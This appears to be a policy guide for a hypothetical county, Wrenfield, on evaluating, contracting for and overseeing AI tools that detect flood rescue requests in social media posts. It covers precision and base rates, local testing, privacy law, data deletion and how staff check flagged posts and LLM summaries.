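precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

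Small changes in the false positive rate greatly affect the number of false alerts, because the rate applies to almost every post collected. The table is based on a constant recall of 92 per cent and three minutes to check each alert.

| False positive rate | Genuine requests flagged | Irrelevant posts flagged | Precision | Time to check all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 460 | 1,990 | 19% | 122 hours |
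| 0.5% | 460 | 498 | 48% | 48 hours |
| 0.2% | 460 | 199 | 70% | 33 hours |

Two products that a vendor would advertise as "98 per cent" and "99.8 per cent" accurate on irrelevant posts therefore differ by almost 90 hours of staff time. With one checker on duty around the clock for three days, Wrenfield has only 72 hours, so it could not get through the first product's alerts before the flood was over.

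A buyer should ask for recall and the false positive rate at the same cut-off score, because raising the cut-off lowers both. Otherwise a vendor can quote the recall from a lenient cut-off alongside the false positive rate from a strict one.

### What a score of 0.919 means

Research papers often report F1, which combines precision and recall. It is twice their product divided by their sum, and it runs from 0 to 1. A low value for either lowers F1 sharply, so software cannot get a high F1 by flagging almost everything when genuine cases are rare.

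In *VictimFinder*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2022) trained ten models to recognise rescue requests posted during Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. The best model, which used BERT, reached an F1 of 0.919, with recall of 93.3 per cent and precision of 89.7 per cent. Given that precision, an agency might expect about nine in ten alerts to be real.

That expectation depends on the mix of posts in the test. The team began with 25 million tweets that contained words such as "harvey", "flood" or "rescue". They kept the 3,191 original English tweets that included a ZIP code from coastal Texas. Of these, 1,935 (60.6 per cent) asked for help. In Wrenfield's collection, 0.5 per cent of posts ask for help.

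With such a high share of genuine requests, software that flagged every post would have an F1 of about 0.75, compared with about 0.01 in Wrenfield.

Zhou and colleagues did not report a false positive rate, but their figures imply that the best model flagged about 16.5 per cent of irrelevant posts, if the test posts had the same mix of relevant and irrelevant posts as the full set. At that rate, Wrenfield would get about 467 genuine alerts and 16,400 false ones. Precision would fall below 3 per cent and F1 to about 0.05, even though the model would be the same.

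Results in practice would probably be better than this estimate, because the irrelevant tweets in the test were unusually hard to reject. Most concerned the hurricane, and all contained a Texas ZIP code. Much of what a broad query collects is easier to reject. The estimate is also rough, because the team tested on a tenth of the tweets, which would include only about 125 irrelevant ones.

The choice of irrelevant posts in a test can change results for LLMs too. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) asked models to tell whether a particular person had written a post. They chose the posts by other people in several ways, such as at random, from similar topics or from the person's followers. This choice changed the five LLMs' accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. The task was not disaster work, but a seller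 could likewise make a disaster classifier appear to raise few false alarms by filling the test with obviously irrelevant posts, such as posts about football.

The Harvey results also show why buyers should not choose a product by its F1 score. One older model had a recall of 96.3 per cent, higher than the winner's, and Zhou and colleagues suggest it for situations where missing a request matters most. By the same arithmetic, it flagged about 42 per cent of irrelevant posts. In Wrenfield it would find 15 more requests than the winner but raise roughly 25,000 more false alarms, so an office of three would never reach the extra requests.

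### What public evaluations offer

A comparison is fairer when every developer gets the same posts and scoring rules. From 2018 to 2021, NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) ran a series of such comparisons, called Incident Streams. Each team's software sorted tweets from past disasters into about 25 types of information, including requests for search and rescue, and rated how urgently an officer should see each one. A successor, CrisisFACTS, began in 2022 and added news, Reddit and Facebook. Teams had to produce a daily list of short facts about each disaster, ranked by importance and linked to the messages that supported them.

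Both series reflected an agency's needs better than a single F1 score does, because they included urgency and sources in the task. They are now mainly useful as models for a local test. Most of the software that teams entered is older than the LLMs on sale today, so a good ranking in 2021 is weak evidence of how well a product will work in 2026.

Newer systems attempt more. One, described in *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), prompts LLMs to find reports of flooding, damaged buildings and broken gas pipes, map them, group those that are close together and summarise them. Another sorts requests and offers into detailed categories of supplies, people and actions, and estimates whether anyone could act on them. Zhou and Zhan warn that a model with high average accuracy can still be unusable if it misses urgent rescue requests or fails on an unfamiliar disaster.

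Published scores also go out of date quickly. Davoudi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was the best of the models they tested, with an average F1 of 0.845 against about 0.75 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Developers have since replaced all three with newer models. A county can avoid this problem by keeping its own set of test posts, which staff can run on whatever model the vendor is using that month.

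### Building a local test

A test needs posts whose correct labels are already known. Researchers have shared many of these for free. CrisisNLP's *Resources for Research on Crisis Informatics Topics* includes tweets from the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, that people sorted into humanitarian categories. The archive that Belcastro and colleagues used has about 77,000 labelled tweets. Wrenfield can add posts from its own past floods and from neighbouring counties, and write some itself to cover known problems such as the two Mill Streets.

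**Tests should use disasters that the software has not seen.** Zhou and colleagues divided the Harvey tweets at random, training the model on eight-tenths of them and testing it on another tenth from the same week and the same towns. Place names, hashtags and ways of writing vary between disasters. As Zhou and Zhan point out, a model can therefore score well on a random split by memorising the event. During Harvey, volunteers told people to use the hashtag #HarveySOS. A model that learned to look for it would do well on the rest of the Harvey tweets, but the hashtag would not help it in Wrenfield. Zhou and colleagues list their reliance on a single event as a limitation.

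The same problem can affect an LLM that was not specifically trained on disaster posts, because its developer may have included public archives of them, with their labels, in the general training text. Davoudi and colleagues guarded against this by collecting tweets written after their models' training had ended. The leading models did no worse on the new tweets, which is reassuring, but the researchers had not published the labels for those tweets, so the models could not have learned them. Wrenfield should include recent local posts in its test and keep their labels from the vendor. Whoever writes the LLM's prompt should not see the labels either, because they could fit the prompt to one particular flood, just as training can fit a model to one.

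**Results should be reported separately for each language.** The European prototype's accuracy dropped on posts in German, which its classifier had not learned, and the Harvey models worked only in English. An overall score may not reveal this kind of failure. Suppose 50 of Wrenfield's 500 requests are in Spanish, and the software finds 430 of the 450 English requests but only 30 of the 50 Spanish ones. Its overall recall is still 92 per cent, even though it misses two in five of the Spanish requests for help. Test posts should come from people who speak the language locally, because machine translations of English posts are likely to lack the slang, spelling and mixed languages that cause errors.

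**Tests should measure geolocation separately.** Finding a request, extracting the address and turning it into coordinates are separate steps, and each can fail. If the software finds 460 of 500 requests and puts 80 per cent of those in the right place, it has correctly mapped 368, or 74 per cent of all requests. A vendor that quotes only the 92 per cent detection rate leaves out the location errors, which could send a boat crew to the wrong place.

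LLMs have improved address extraction. *Geo-knowledge-guided GPT models improve the extraction of location descriptions* (2023) reports gains from giving them geographic knowledge. Posts with a full address are still the easy cases, and every Harvey tweet in the test had a ZIP code. Wrenfield's test should include many posts that name only a street, like the one about the grandmother. Staff should sort the results into right place, wrong place and no place given, because a request pinned in the wrong town may send a boat there, while one marked "location unknown" prompts a phone call.

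**Testers can check a summary by tracing each sentence to its posts.** Belcastro and colleagues assessed their reports with measures of coherence, automated tools and expert opinion. But a coherent sentence can still be false. To test for truth, a checker divides each sentence into separate claims and looks for a post that supports each one. The line "Elderly resident trapped upstairs on Mill Street, Easton" fails because the original post supports neither "upstairs" nor "Easton".

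The checker then picks twenty important posts and looks for them in the summary, because a summary with no false statements may still leave out the only message from a care home.

**The test needs enough posts.** A random sample of 2,000 posts from Wrenfield's collection would contain only about ten rescue requests, too few to measure recall. The county needs a large random sample to measure the false positive rate and a separate set of known rescue requests to measure recall. Those requests should preferably come from sources other than the software, such as volunteers' lists and dispatch records, because staff who check only the posts it flagged won't see the requests it missed.

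The size of each test set limits what the result can prove. If the software finds 92 of 100 known requests, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 96 per cent. If it raises no false alarms on a sample of irrelevant posts, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 per cent confidence that its false positive rate is no higher than three divided by the number of posts. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 per cent would therefore take 1,500 irrelevant posts without a single false alarm. Labelling 1,500 posts at 20 seconds each takes a little over eight hours, which two people could reasonably do over a couple of quiet days.

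**Staff can compare the product with a simpler method.** Lipton's objection to One Concern's figures also applies here. Staff can run a free keyword search for "trapped", "rescue", "can't get out" and "911" on the same posts. If the paid product finds few requests that the search missed, the county could spend the money on another checker.

The last step is a rehearsal. The vendor replays the posts from a past flood at their original speed, the duty team works from the alerts, and somebody disconnects the internet halfway through. Wrenfield can also run the software during a minor flood without acting on its output, then compare its alerts with the 911 log.

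### Setting the pass marks

An agency should write down its pass marks before it sees any results. Otherwise a persuasive demonstration, or money already spent, tends to lead it to lower them. It should base the marks on the permitted use and the staff available. For leads, Wrenfield can start with its 72 hours of checking time. A false positive rate of 1 per cent would produce about 1,455 alerts, and checking them would take all 72 hours, with no breaks and no allowance for the first night, when most posts arrive. A limit of 0.5 per cent leaves a third of the time free.

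The following marks are examples for a county that uses posts only as leads for staff to check.

| What to test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Recall | At least 90% overall and 80% in each main local language, on disasters the software has not seen |
| False positive rate | No more than 0.5%, at the same cut-off as the recall figure |
| Geolocation | No more than 5% of requests in the wrong place, with uncertain ones marked as uncertain |
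| Summaries | A source post for every claim about a person, place or need |
| Speed | An alert within five minutes of the post, at the busiest hour of a past flood |
| Loss of connection | The latest map and list still readable on a county computer |

Some people who have deployed disaster AI think such standards can be too strict. Manzini, a researcher who works on software that assesses damage from drone images, told Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard publication, that current models are already good enough for disaster response. Manzini's team had worried about the effects of mistakes and was surprised that "practitioners really tolerate errors well".

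This argument is good for background awareness, and a county that demanded near-perfect software would end up with none. It is weaker for rescue requests. An officer with a drone image can see from the roof that a label is wrong, but nobody can see a request that the software dropped. Practitioners may tolerate dropped requests mainly because they never learn of them. When a product fails a mark, it is often sensible to allow it a less demanding use. Software that finds 70 per cent of requests and misplaces many of them may still show which part of the county is flooding.

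A vendor may also promise that its product filters out machine-written posts. That feature needs a separate test, since Zhou and Zhan found that detectors using text alone did little better than chance.

### What to put in the contract

A test shows how a product performs on one day, but whether the county can rely on it afterwards depends on the contract. Jensen and colleagues recommend a national clearinghouse that would evaluate products independently and supply model contract language. Until one exists, a small county can ask its state for help, since about 41 per cent of states had adopted purchasing terms specific to AI by 2025. Local governments also acquire AI through free subscriptions, donations, purchasing cards or contracts that another body negotiated, and in these cases nobody may have checked whether the terms suit rescue work. A free product needs the same terms as a paid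 one. Seattle paid nothing for its service, but its staff still had to redo the shelter plan.

The county should first make sure that it will have access to source posts. Every alert, pin and summary sentence should link to the original text and show when it was posted and why the software assigned it to that location. The county also needs to sample the posts that the software collected and rejected, because it cannot measure recall without them. Vendors may object that a platform's rules prevent them from sharing full posts. The county should resolve this before signing a contract, because staff cannot verify a vendor's paraphrase without seeing the original post.

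Test results may no longer apply once the vendor changes the model, so the contract could require 30 days' warning, a description of the change, and time for the county to run its test posts on the new version before it goes live. During an emergency, the vendor should change nothing without the county's consent, except to repair a fault. The clause has to cover any outside LLM the product uses, because that model's developer can update or withdraw it without consulting the vendor. If the new version fails, the county should be able to return to the previous one for as long as the vendor can still run it.

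The contract should set a response time for support during a disaster, such as a qualified engineer on the phone within 15 minutes at any hour while the county has declared an emergency. A general promise of "24/7 support" may mean a chatbot or a ticket number. Jensen and colleagues suggest asking what level of availability the vendor guarantees, whether its servers are in more than one region, and what customers can do if its systems fail during an incident. Wrenfield could prepare for such a failure by having the current list saved automatically to a county computer every 15 minutes, ready to print.

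The contract should also let the county show its test results to other agencies and bring in an outside reviewer, which McDonald said would have made Seattle more comfortable with One Concern. Some vendors will refuse to disclose their methods, perhaps for good commercial reasons, but they have much less reason to forbid a customer from reporting how many rescue requests the software missed. If the product fails the county's test after an update and the vendor does not fix it within an agreed time, the county should be able to end the contract without penalty and take its records in a format that other software can read.

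## Limiting what is collected about the people who post

Wrenfield can check its software because it has access to original and rejected posts, but this access also gives the county a large file of personal details. After a three-day flood, the county could hold 100,000 posts, with 500 rescue requests and many conversations between friends among them.

A rescue request often reveals things that its writer would not normally tell a stranger. The post about the grandmother gives her street, mentions that she cannot manage stairs and implies that nobody is with her. Other people might write that a child is alone in the house, or that a husband's oxygen will run out by evening. A family that has left safely and asks someone to fetch the dog also reveals to potential burglars that the house is empty.

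Copying this information into a county file can harm people's privacy even though it is already public. On the platform, each post is one among thousands, and the writer can delete it once the danger has passed. In the county's file, an employee can search for everyone on Mill Street who is old and alone, and the entry stays there until someone removes it. The software also adds details. Geolocation can turn the granddaughter's phrase "my grandmother's on Mill Street" into a particular house, and an LLM may put "elderly, limited mobility" in a column that staff can sort, so the county ends up with a list of frail people and their addresses.

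### Whether a plea for help is consent

Someone who writes "Please someone get to her" wants strangers to read the post and act on it. An agency that asked for permission before sending a boat would risk the grandmother's life to protect her privacy. Best (2017) takes the argument much further. In *Operational use of Publicly Available Internet Social Media for Situational Awareness Initiative*, Best asked the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for everything that one of its monitoring programmes had collected, arguing that nobody can reasonably expect privacy in openly available material.

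The plea is consent to what a rescue requires, such as giving the address to a boat crew or ringing a neighbour, but it is much weaker as consent to anything else. The granddaughter posted because 911 did not answer, so she had little choice. The grandmother, whose address and infirmity are in the post, did not write it and may not know it exists. In its *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, the International Committee of the Red Cross likewise advises aid organisations not to rely on consent when people are in no position to refuse, and to use another legal basis, such as protecting life.

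Asking for rescue in a public post does not imply consent to every other use of that post. Suppose a man on a roof gives his name so that a boat can find him, and a police analyst matches it to an old warrant. Or a mother asks for rescue and adds that her husband is afraid of the shelter because he has no papers, and an immigration officer sees the post. Or a homeowner asks for a boat and mentions that the basement floods every spring but never like this, and an insurer uses the remark to dispute the claim. These people would probably not have agreed to such uses, and others who hear what happened may decide not to post.

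There is some evidence of such fear. Aoun Angueira (2025), in *As hurricane season collides with immigration agenda, fears increase*, interviewed a farm worker in Florida without legal status who no longer knew whether a storm shelter was safe for her. A Houston nonprofit reported that families entitled to federal disaster aid might not apply, for fear that other agencies would see their information. These accounts come from a few people and the groups that support them, and concern shelters and aid applications, so they do not show how many rescue requests go unposted. They are consistent, however, with a practitioner's earlier complaint that people would not tell the government where they were.

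A county can limit what the police may use the data for. For example, a deputy who receives an address in order to rescue someone should not run that person's name through a warrant database. Barring the police from the data altogether would not work in many places, because sheriff's deputies may be crewing the rescue boats.

### Grounds for collection under EU law

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers information about anyone who can be identified, whatever their nationality or place of residence. Under recital 26, part of the non-binding preamble, identification includes singling a person out by any means someone is reasonably likely to use. Deleting the granddaughter's username therefore does not make her post anonymous, because the address may identify her grandmother and anyone can find the writer by searching for the exact words. Replacing names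 with codes, known as pseudonymisation, also leaves the data within the GDPR if someone could reverse it. The GDPR does not cover a count of requests per district if the districts are large enough that no one can be singled out.

The granddaughter probably has no duties under the GDPR, because it exempts purely personal activity, which can include social networking. An agency that copies her post cannot use that exemption.

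The agency needs one of six legal grounds to process the data, and two suit rescue work: protecting someone's vital interests and carrying out a public task. The first seems well suited to floods. According to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *Vital Interests (Article 6(1)(d) GDPR)*, it covers serious threats to health as well as immediate danger to life, although the EU's Court of Justice requires a narrow reading. Recital 46, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, mentions humanitarian emergencies, in particular "situations of natural and man-made disasters".

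The vital interests ground covers less of the data in Wrenfield's posts than it seems to. It fits the grandmother's address, because she is the one in danger. It fits the granddaughter's account details less well, because the agency would be using one person's data to save another. Recital 46 allows that only where no other ground clearly applies. The ground fits the 99,500 irrelevant posts worst, since most of their writers need no rescue. According to *Vital interests*, guidance from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the ground is less likely to suit large-scale processing, though disasters may be an exception under recital 46.

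Public task is therefore the safer ground for collecting posts in bulk. *Article 6 lawfulness of processing* requires EU or national law to lay down the basis for it, and that law may also specify the types of data and who may receive them. A European fire service should find the clause in its civil protection law that tasks it with monitoring emergencies, and check whether the clause is broad enough to include reading posts. It can then rely on vital interests only for individual rescues.

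Health details such as "She can't do the stairs" need a further justification, because the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health, religion and ethnic origin. Article 9 has its own exception for vital interests, but only where the person is physically or legally unable to consent. *Vital interest and data protection*, from Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD), gives the example of an unconscious patient. The grandmother is conscious but cannot be reached. An agency can reasonably argue that someone whose phone is dead cannot consent, but that argument gets weaker once a neighbour has reached her. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public about themselves, but it would not apply here because her granddaughter published the information.

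An agency can avoid much of this difficulty by recording the help needed and leaving out the diagnosis. A crew needs to know that the person must be carried, but rarely why. Agencies should also not use software to guess people's religion or ethnic origin from their names and language, since this creates sensitive data that nobody posted.

A legal ground for using data in a rescue does not cover every other use. Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them, so selling the data to an insurer would be very hard to defend. Police use is more complicated, because a separate EU directive governs data that authorities use to investigate crime, and national law may allow or even require a transfer. These duties apply in addition to any under the AI Act.

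The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed their position on amendments that the Council of the European Union presents as simplification in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so an agency buying a system now should plan on the current definition.

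### US monitoring programmes and the EPIC dispute

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Federal agencies instead publish two kinds of document about systems that handle personal data. A privacy impact assessment describes what a system collects and how the agency will reduce the risks. A system of records notice, which the Privacy Act of 1974 requires, covers any records that staff look up by a person's name or another identifier, and lists who may receive them. The Act protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. Neither document binds a county, but the ones DHS wrote for social media monitoring show how a disaster tool can come to be used for other purposes.

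After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, DHS analysts read public forums, blogs and message boards to support the relief effort. In its privacy assessment, DHS promised not to set up user accounts and said it had not designed the work to collect personal data. By February 2011, it had announced that its operations centre would monitor public sites for general situational awareness, rather than in response to a particular disaster (DHS, 2011). According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, analysts could now create accounts under fictitious names, and the department could keep personal information for up to five years and share it with foreign governments and private companies.

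EPIC asked for the programme's records in April 2011, received none, and sued in December. The following month DHS released 285 pages. EPIC told Congress that these showed DHS had paid the defence contractor General Dynamics more than $11 million to monitor social networks and news organisations. DHS told the contractor to look for reports that "reflect adversely" on the US government or DHS, and to capture public reaction to major government proposals. One sample report summarised opposition among residents of Standish, Michigan, to a possible plan to move Guantánamo detainees to the local prison, and quoted people who had commented online.

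At a House hearing in February 2012, DHS officials testified that the department did not monitor public reaction to government proposals. EPIC pointed out that the department's own documents contradicted this, and several committee members supported its call to suspend the programme. EPIC is an advocacy group and was arguing against the programme, and by its own account the documents contained an instruction for analysts to redirect critical reports that would otherwise have gone to other agencies. But the instruction to look for criticism was in DHS's own documents, so the evidence for it does not depend on EPIC's interpretation.

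An emergency office has good reasons to read some criticism. If fifty people complain that a shelter has no water, the office needs to know. Wrenfield can record "no water at Easton school, many reports" without recording who complained. The Standish report had no such use, because nobody in Standish needed rescuing.

DHS kept the programme but described it more precisely. Under an April 2013 assessment, quoted in beSpacific's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Office of Operations Coordination and Planning*, analysts extract and store only authorised details from a web page. After a routine review, DHS (2015) adjusted the categories of people whose details it could hold, including reporters and public officials. Extracting only what is needed works when a person reads one page at a time, but a post-analysis system saves everything that matches the query and sorts it afterwards. A county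 that wants the same protection has to delete what it does not need.

The closest federal model for handling rescue requests is DHS's *Operational Use of Publicly Available Social Media Internet Sources for Situational Awareness* (2016), the notice that covers FEMA's monitoring. FEMA staff search by keyword and hashtag, and generally do not seek personal data or interact with the people who post. When a life may be at risk, they can collect the person's name, account, location, contact details and physical condition, and pass them to first responders. They then redact personal data from their own reports. The programme was not meant to be a "virtual 911", according to Nextgov's *FEMA tunes into social media for operations* (2016).

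These limits on collection are good, and a county could copy most of them, but the limits on reuse are much weaker. Under the same notice, FEMA may share the records with other parts of DHS for law enforcement, immigration and intelligence work, and with outside authorities when a record points to a possible violation of any law. FEMA had not yet set a date for deleting the records. The records may also include links to the original posts, so a reader of a redacted report could follow a link and find the name FEMA had removed, unless the writer had deleted the post.

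DHS uses the term "situational awareness" loosely. In the DHS Privacy Office's *DHS Social Media Update* (2016), it means passive observation with minimal personal data, while most of the department's social media collection served operational uses such as screening people. Yet the border agency's keyword monitoring has a separate DHS assessment titled *Social Media Situational Awareness*. The label alone will not restrain anyone, so a county's list of permitted uses has to be more specific.

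Later events make the sharing clause look like a more practical concern. Members of Congress raised concerns in early 2025 about access to FEMA data by the Department of Government Efficiency, a White House cost-cutting body outside DHS, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA and Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (2025). From summer 2025, the administration moved dozens of FEMA staff to immigration enforcement, according to a House Democrats' report covered in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Assigning FEMA staff to immigration enforcement hurt disaster work, House report says* (2026). Neither case involved rescue posts, but together they show that the people and systems holding disaster data can come under new direction within months, while the data collected under the old promises remains.

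### Platform rules against surveillance

Platforms also set limits through the terms on which they supply data. In 2016 the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that Geofeedia, a company that mapped posts, had marketed its product to police for monitoring protests. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access. In 2017 Facebook and Instagram added an explicit ban on surveillance tools to their developer rules. Twitter, now X, also prohibited developers from supplying its data for surveillance and required them to remove stored copies of posts that users had deleted.

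A post-analysis system maps posts, much like the product Geofeedia sold. If Wrenfield gives detectives a login, the vendor may be in breach of its agreement with the platform, and the county could lose its feed during a flood. The deletion rule also creates a problem. When a rescue request disappears, the family may be safe, or it may have become afraid of who was reading. The checker should note the time of removal and try to reach the household before closing the case. Since platforms often revise their terms, the vendor should confirm in writing which rules apply and that the county's use complies with them.

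### How personal data leaves the agency

Jensen and colleagues identified potential privacy risk in 94 per cent of the products in their survey for RAND. They counted any product that showed evidence of collecting or processing sensitive kinds of data, such as personal details, locations, health information or the content of communications. Most products handled three or more kinds. The figure gives little indication of how well vendors protect the data. Any system that maps rescue requests would meet the same criterion.

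Other figures in the survey are more useful for telling vendors apart. Jensen and colleagues found specific legal concerns, such as lawsuits or regulatory action, for 22 per cent of products, and security concerns, such as known breaches, for 21 per cent. Patent disputes were the most common legal concern, followed by lawsuits over the handling of personal data. About 60 per cent of the companies publish evidence of their security measures, such as certificates, but some certified companies had still suffered breaches. A buyer should ask what a lawsuit was about before ruling a product out, and what a certificate covers before relying on it.

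Jensen and colleagues also list the risk that some products send users' prompts, documents or personal data to an outside LLM provider. A county could easily think it is sharing posts with only one vendor when a second company is processing them too.

Staff can cause the same kind of disclosure without any vendor. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary employee of the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the authority had not authorised. The spreadsheet contained data about applicants to a programme that buys, rebuilds or raises flood-prone homes after the 2022 floods. According to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the upload exposed details of 2,031 people, including names, addresses, dates of birth and sensitive health information.

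The public learned of the breach about seven months later. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave the first estimate of "up to 3000" people, and Times News Group's *NSW authority’s AI breach exposes 2000+ locals* (2025) reported that the authority confirmed the lower figure in mid-October. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had published the data or that a third party had accessed it. The authority has since restricted manual downloads from its systems, blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and expanded staff training.

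These were recovery records that people had submitted on a form, but a list of rescue requests would look much the same in a spreadsheet. A similar upload could happen in US offices, where, as noted earlier, some staff use LLMs through personal accounts. Participants from organisations without an approved LLM told Greenberg and Anderson that they worried about what their teams were doing with the tools. One pointed out that updates had added AI features to phone, email and office software, so an office may have them without having decided to adopt them.

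A ban on unapproved chatbots is likely to fail by itself on the first night of a flood, when one employee has 2,000 posts to read and a chatbot on their phone. Setting up an approved LLM takes money and staff time, but it lets the county negotiate how long the provider keeps the data and forbid the provider to train models on it. Restricting downloads also helps, because employees can't upload a spreadsheet if the system won't let them export one. This makes it harder for staff to produce a list quickly for a partner agency, so the data officer should be able to approve an export by phone.

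### Choices for the data officer

By default, the county should search for flood-related posts that mention Wrenfield's streets, not for everything that a particular resident has written. Police and immigration officers would find the search by person more useful, because it gathers information about an individual. The search by place should match places named in the text as well as the writer's location.

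The county can reasonably make an exception and follow the accounts of its volunteer flood spotters and of care homes that have agreed to it. A checker working on a lead may also need to open the writer's recent posts to see whether help has arrived, but can do that without saving them. Making the stored list searchable by street and time, but not by name, also helps. When the granddaughter rings to ask whether anyone has seen her post, staff will have to ask her for the address, which takes a few seconds.

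**Whether to keep names.** Removing the writer's name when a post is collected protects her, but staff then can't ask her which Mill Street she meant, tell her that her grandmother is safe, or as easily spot one account making several false reports. When a post is used as a lead, the county should keep the account name while the case is open, show it only to the checker, and delete it and the link to the post soon after the case closes. The county doesn't need names for background awareness, because a trend map works just as well without them.

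**Shared maps should mask addresses.** The boat crew needs the exact house, but the hospital, the power company and the public do not. A common method is to round the coordinates. Rounding latitude to two decimal places moves a pin north or south by up to about half a kilometre, which hides a house in the middle of Easton but not a farm with no neighbours. Grouping requests by the number of homes works better. The public map could show totals for areas of at least 100 households and leave out any total below five, since neighbours in a small village can work out who made "one request for oxygen".

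Masking makes it harder for volunteers with their own boats to help. If the county relies on them, it can give addresses one at a time to a named coordinator who has agreed to follow the same rules as county staff. Publishing the whole list would be quicker and might save someone in a flood that has overwhelmed every official crew. The official in command should decide openly whether to publish it and, if it is published, take it down as soon as the crews catch up.

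Records should have different deletion dates because they stop being useful at different times. A single date would be too early for some and too late for most. These are examples for Wrenfield.

| Record | Example of a deletion date | What the county gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the software rejected | Seven days after collection, except a random sample for testing | A later search for missed requests |
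| Leads that the checker rejected | 30 days after the flood ends | Some material for studying false alarms |
| Names, accounts and health details in confirmed requests | 30 days after staff confirm that the person is safe | An easy way to offer help later |
| Test posts with invented names and house numbers | When staff replace the test | Some realism in testing geolocation |

The first row does the most good because it lets the county delete about 98,000 of the 99,500 irrelevant posts within days. A random sample of the other 1,500 is enough for the false-alarm test described earlier. The county needs to keep the decision log longer, but the log can use case numbers instead of names.

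The county's lawyer should check the deletion dates before anyone adopts them. State law may set minimum periods for keeping public records, and staff normally cannot delete records once somebody has requested them or sued. Best's request to DHS shows that people do ask for whole collections. The vendor and its LLM provider need to follow the same dates, because deleting the county's copy achieves little if they keep theirs.

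The director can sign a short rule allowing staff and vendors to use the posts only to find and help people in the current emergency and to test the software. The rule should forbid selling the posts or using them for advertising, insurance, immigration enforcement or routine police searches. It needs an exception for immediate danger to life, such as a threat to shoot at rescue crews, and the data officer should record each use of it.

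Such a rule may cause police to miss evidence of a crime that someone posted publicly. It also stops the recovery office from using the rescue list to find families who need housing, which could mean that survivors have to repeat their story, something a company described by Greenberg and Anderson is building a tool to reduce. Staff can easily reduce the problem for recovery by asking people, once they are safe and can actually refuse, whether they want their details passed on.

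A county also cannot guarantee that the director's rule will hold, because a court order or state statute may override it and a new director may repeal it. The county should admit this in its public notice about the system and give the deletion dates, since it cannot hand over records it has deleted.

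## Checking the output during a disaster

When the river overflows, the software's alerts go first to the checker on shift, who decides which are good enough to act on. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things an effective overseer of an AI system needs: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. In Wrenfield, the checker has causal power if a correction changes what the boat crews see, and epistemic access if they can quickly open the original posts. Self-control depends largely on whether the checker has had enough sleep. A checker has fitting intentions if they are trying to find mistakes rather than just empty the queue.

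The screen should show the original post with its photos and replies, the time of posting, any copies, the map pin, and the words the software used to place the pin. The checker should be able to change the category, move the pin, split an entry that combines two households, join two entries that describe one, and set the label. Nobody should be able to edit the original text. Corrections also have to survive the next update. If the software redraws the map every five minutes, for example, it must not move a corrected pin back to the wrong town.

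A supervisor can undo all of this by judging checkers on posts per hour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case review turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and argues that overriding the machine should not hurt a reviewer's career. A checker who spends ten minutes on the phone establishing that a house is in Westfold has done better work than one who accepts ten map pins in that time without checking them.

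### Checking one flagged post

The checker receives the post about the grandmother on Mill Street as a rescue request with a map pin in Easton, then works through six steps.

1. Open the original and read all of it, including the replies. The words "my grandmother's" show that the writer is a relative who may be far away, and a reply from an hour later may say that the grandmother is safe.
2. Look for the first person to post it. Forty accounts have copied the plea, but only the granddaughter knows which house she meant. Searching for the exact words and sorting by time will usually lead to her. If the earliest post begins "a friend asked me to share this", the checker has to keep looking.
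3. Confirm the place and time. A photo may show a shop or bridge that exists in only one of the two towns, and the river gauges show whether water could have reached a porch on either Mill Street by 6:40. The granddaughter may also be repeating a phone call from five o'clock, so the time of posting is only the latest time at which the report could have been true.
4. Seek a second source that did not get its information from the first. The forty copies add nothing. The neighbour who described the house in her own words counts if she can see it, and so does a 911 call or a crew on the next street.
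5. Call back where possible. The checker writes privately to the granddaughter from the county's official account, asks for the house number and a phone number, and rings the grandmother or the neighbour. If nobody replies within ten minutes, the checker sets a reminder and takes the next post.
6. Label the post confirmed, unconfirmed or false, and add the time.

"Confirmed" should mean that someone at the scene has answered, or that two independent sources agree on the place and the need. "False" should also require evidence, such as a crew finding the street dry. A lack of reply doesn't show that a post is false, because the person's phone may be dead. Everything else is "unconfirmed", and the checker should note what is missing, for example "no house number, could be Westfold". Without that note, a busy officer may read "unconfirmed" as "probably untrue". The commander, not the checker,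 decides whether to send a boat to an unconfirmed address.

A confirmed label goes out of date, so somebody should ring again before a boat leaves.

### Checking a generated summary

A summary needs a separate procedure, because an LLM can combine accurate posts into a false sentence. Suppose a man is on a roof on Mill Street in Westfold while the grandmother is in her house on the other Mill Street. The LLM may merge them into "Elderly couple on roof, Mill Street". It may also drop a qualifier and turn "I think the bridge is shut, can anyone confirm?" into "Bridge shut". Or it may invent a detail, like the word "upstairs" in the line about the grandmother.

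Nobody can review a summary that changes every few minutes, so the county could issue a fixed edition each hour and send crews only the edition that someone has checked. The checker traces each sentence to its source posts, as in the test before the disaster, and removes any claim that has none. The checker also looks at whether those posts describe the same place and hour, and whether the sentence expresses more certainty than the people who wrote them did. Finally, the checker compares the edition with the list of confirmed requests, in case the LLM has left one out.

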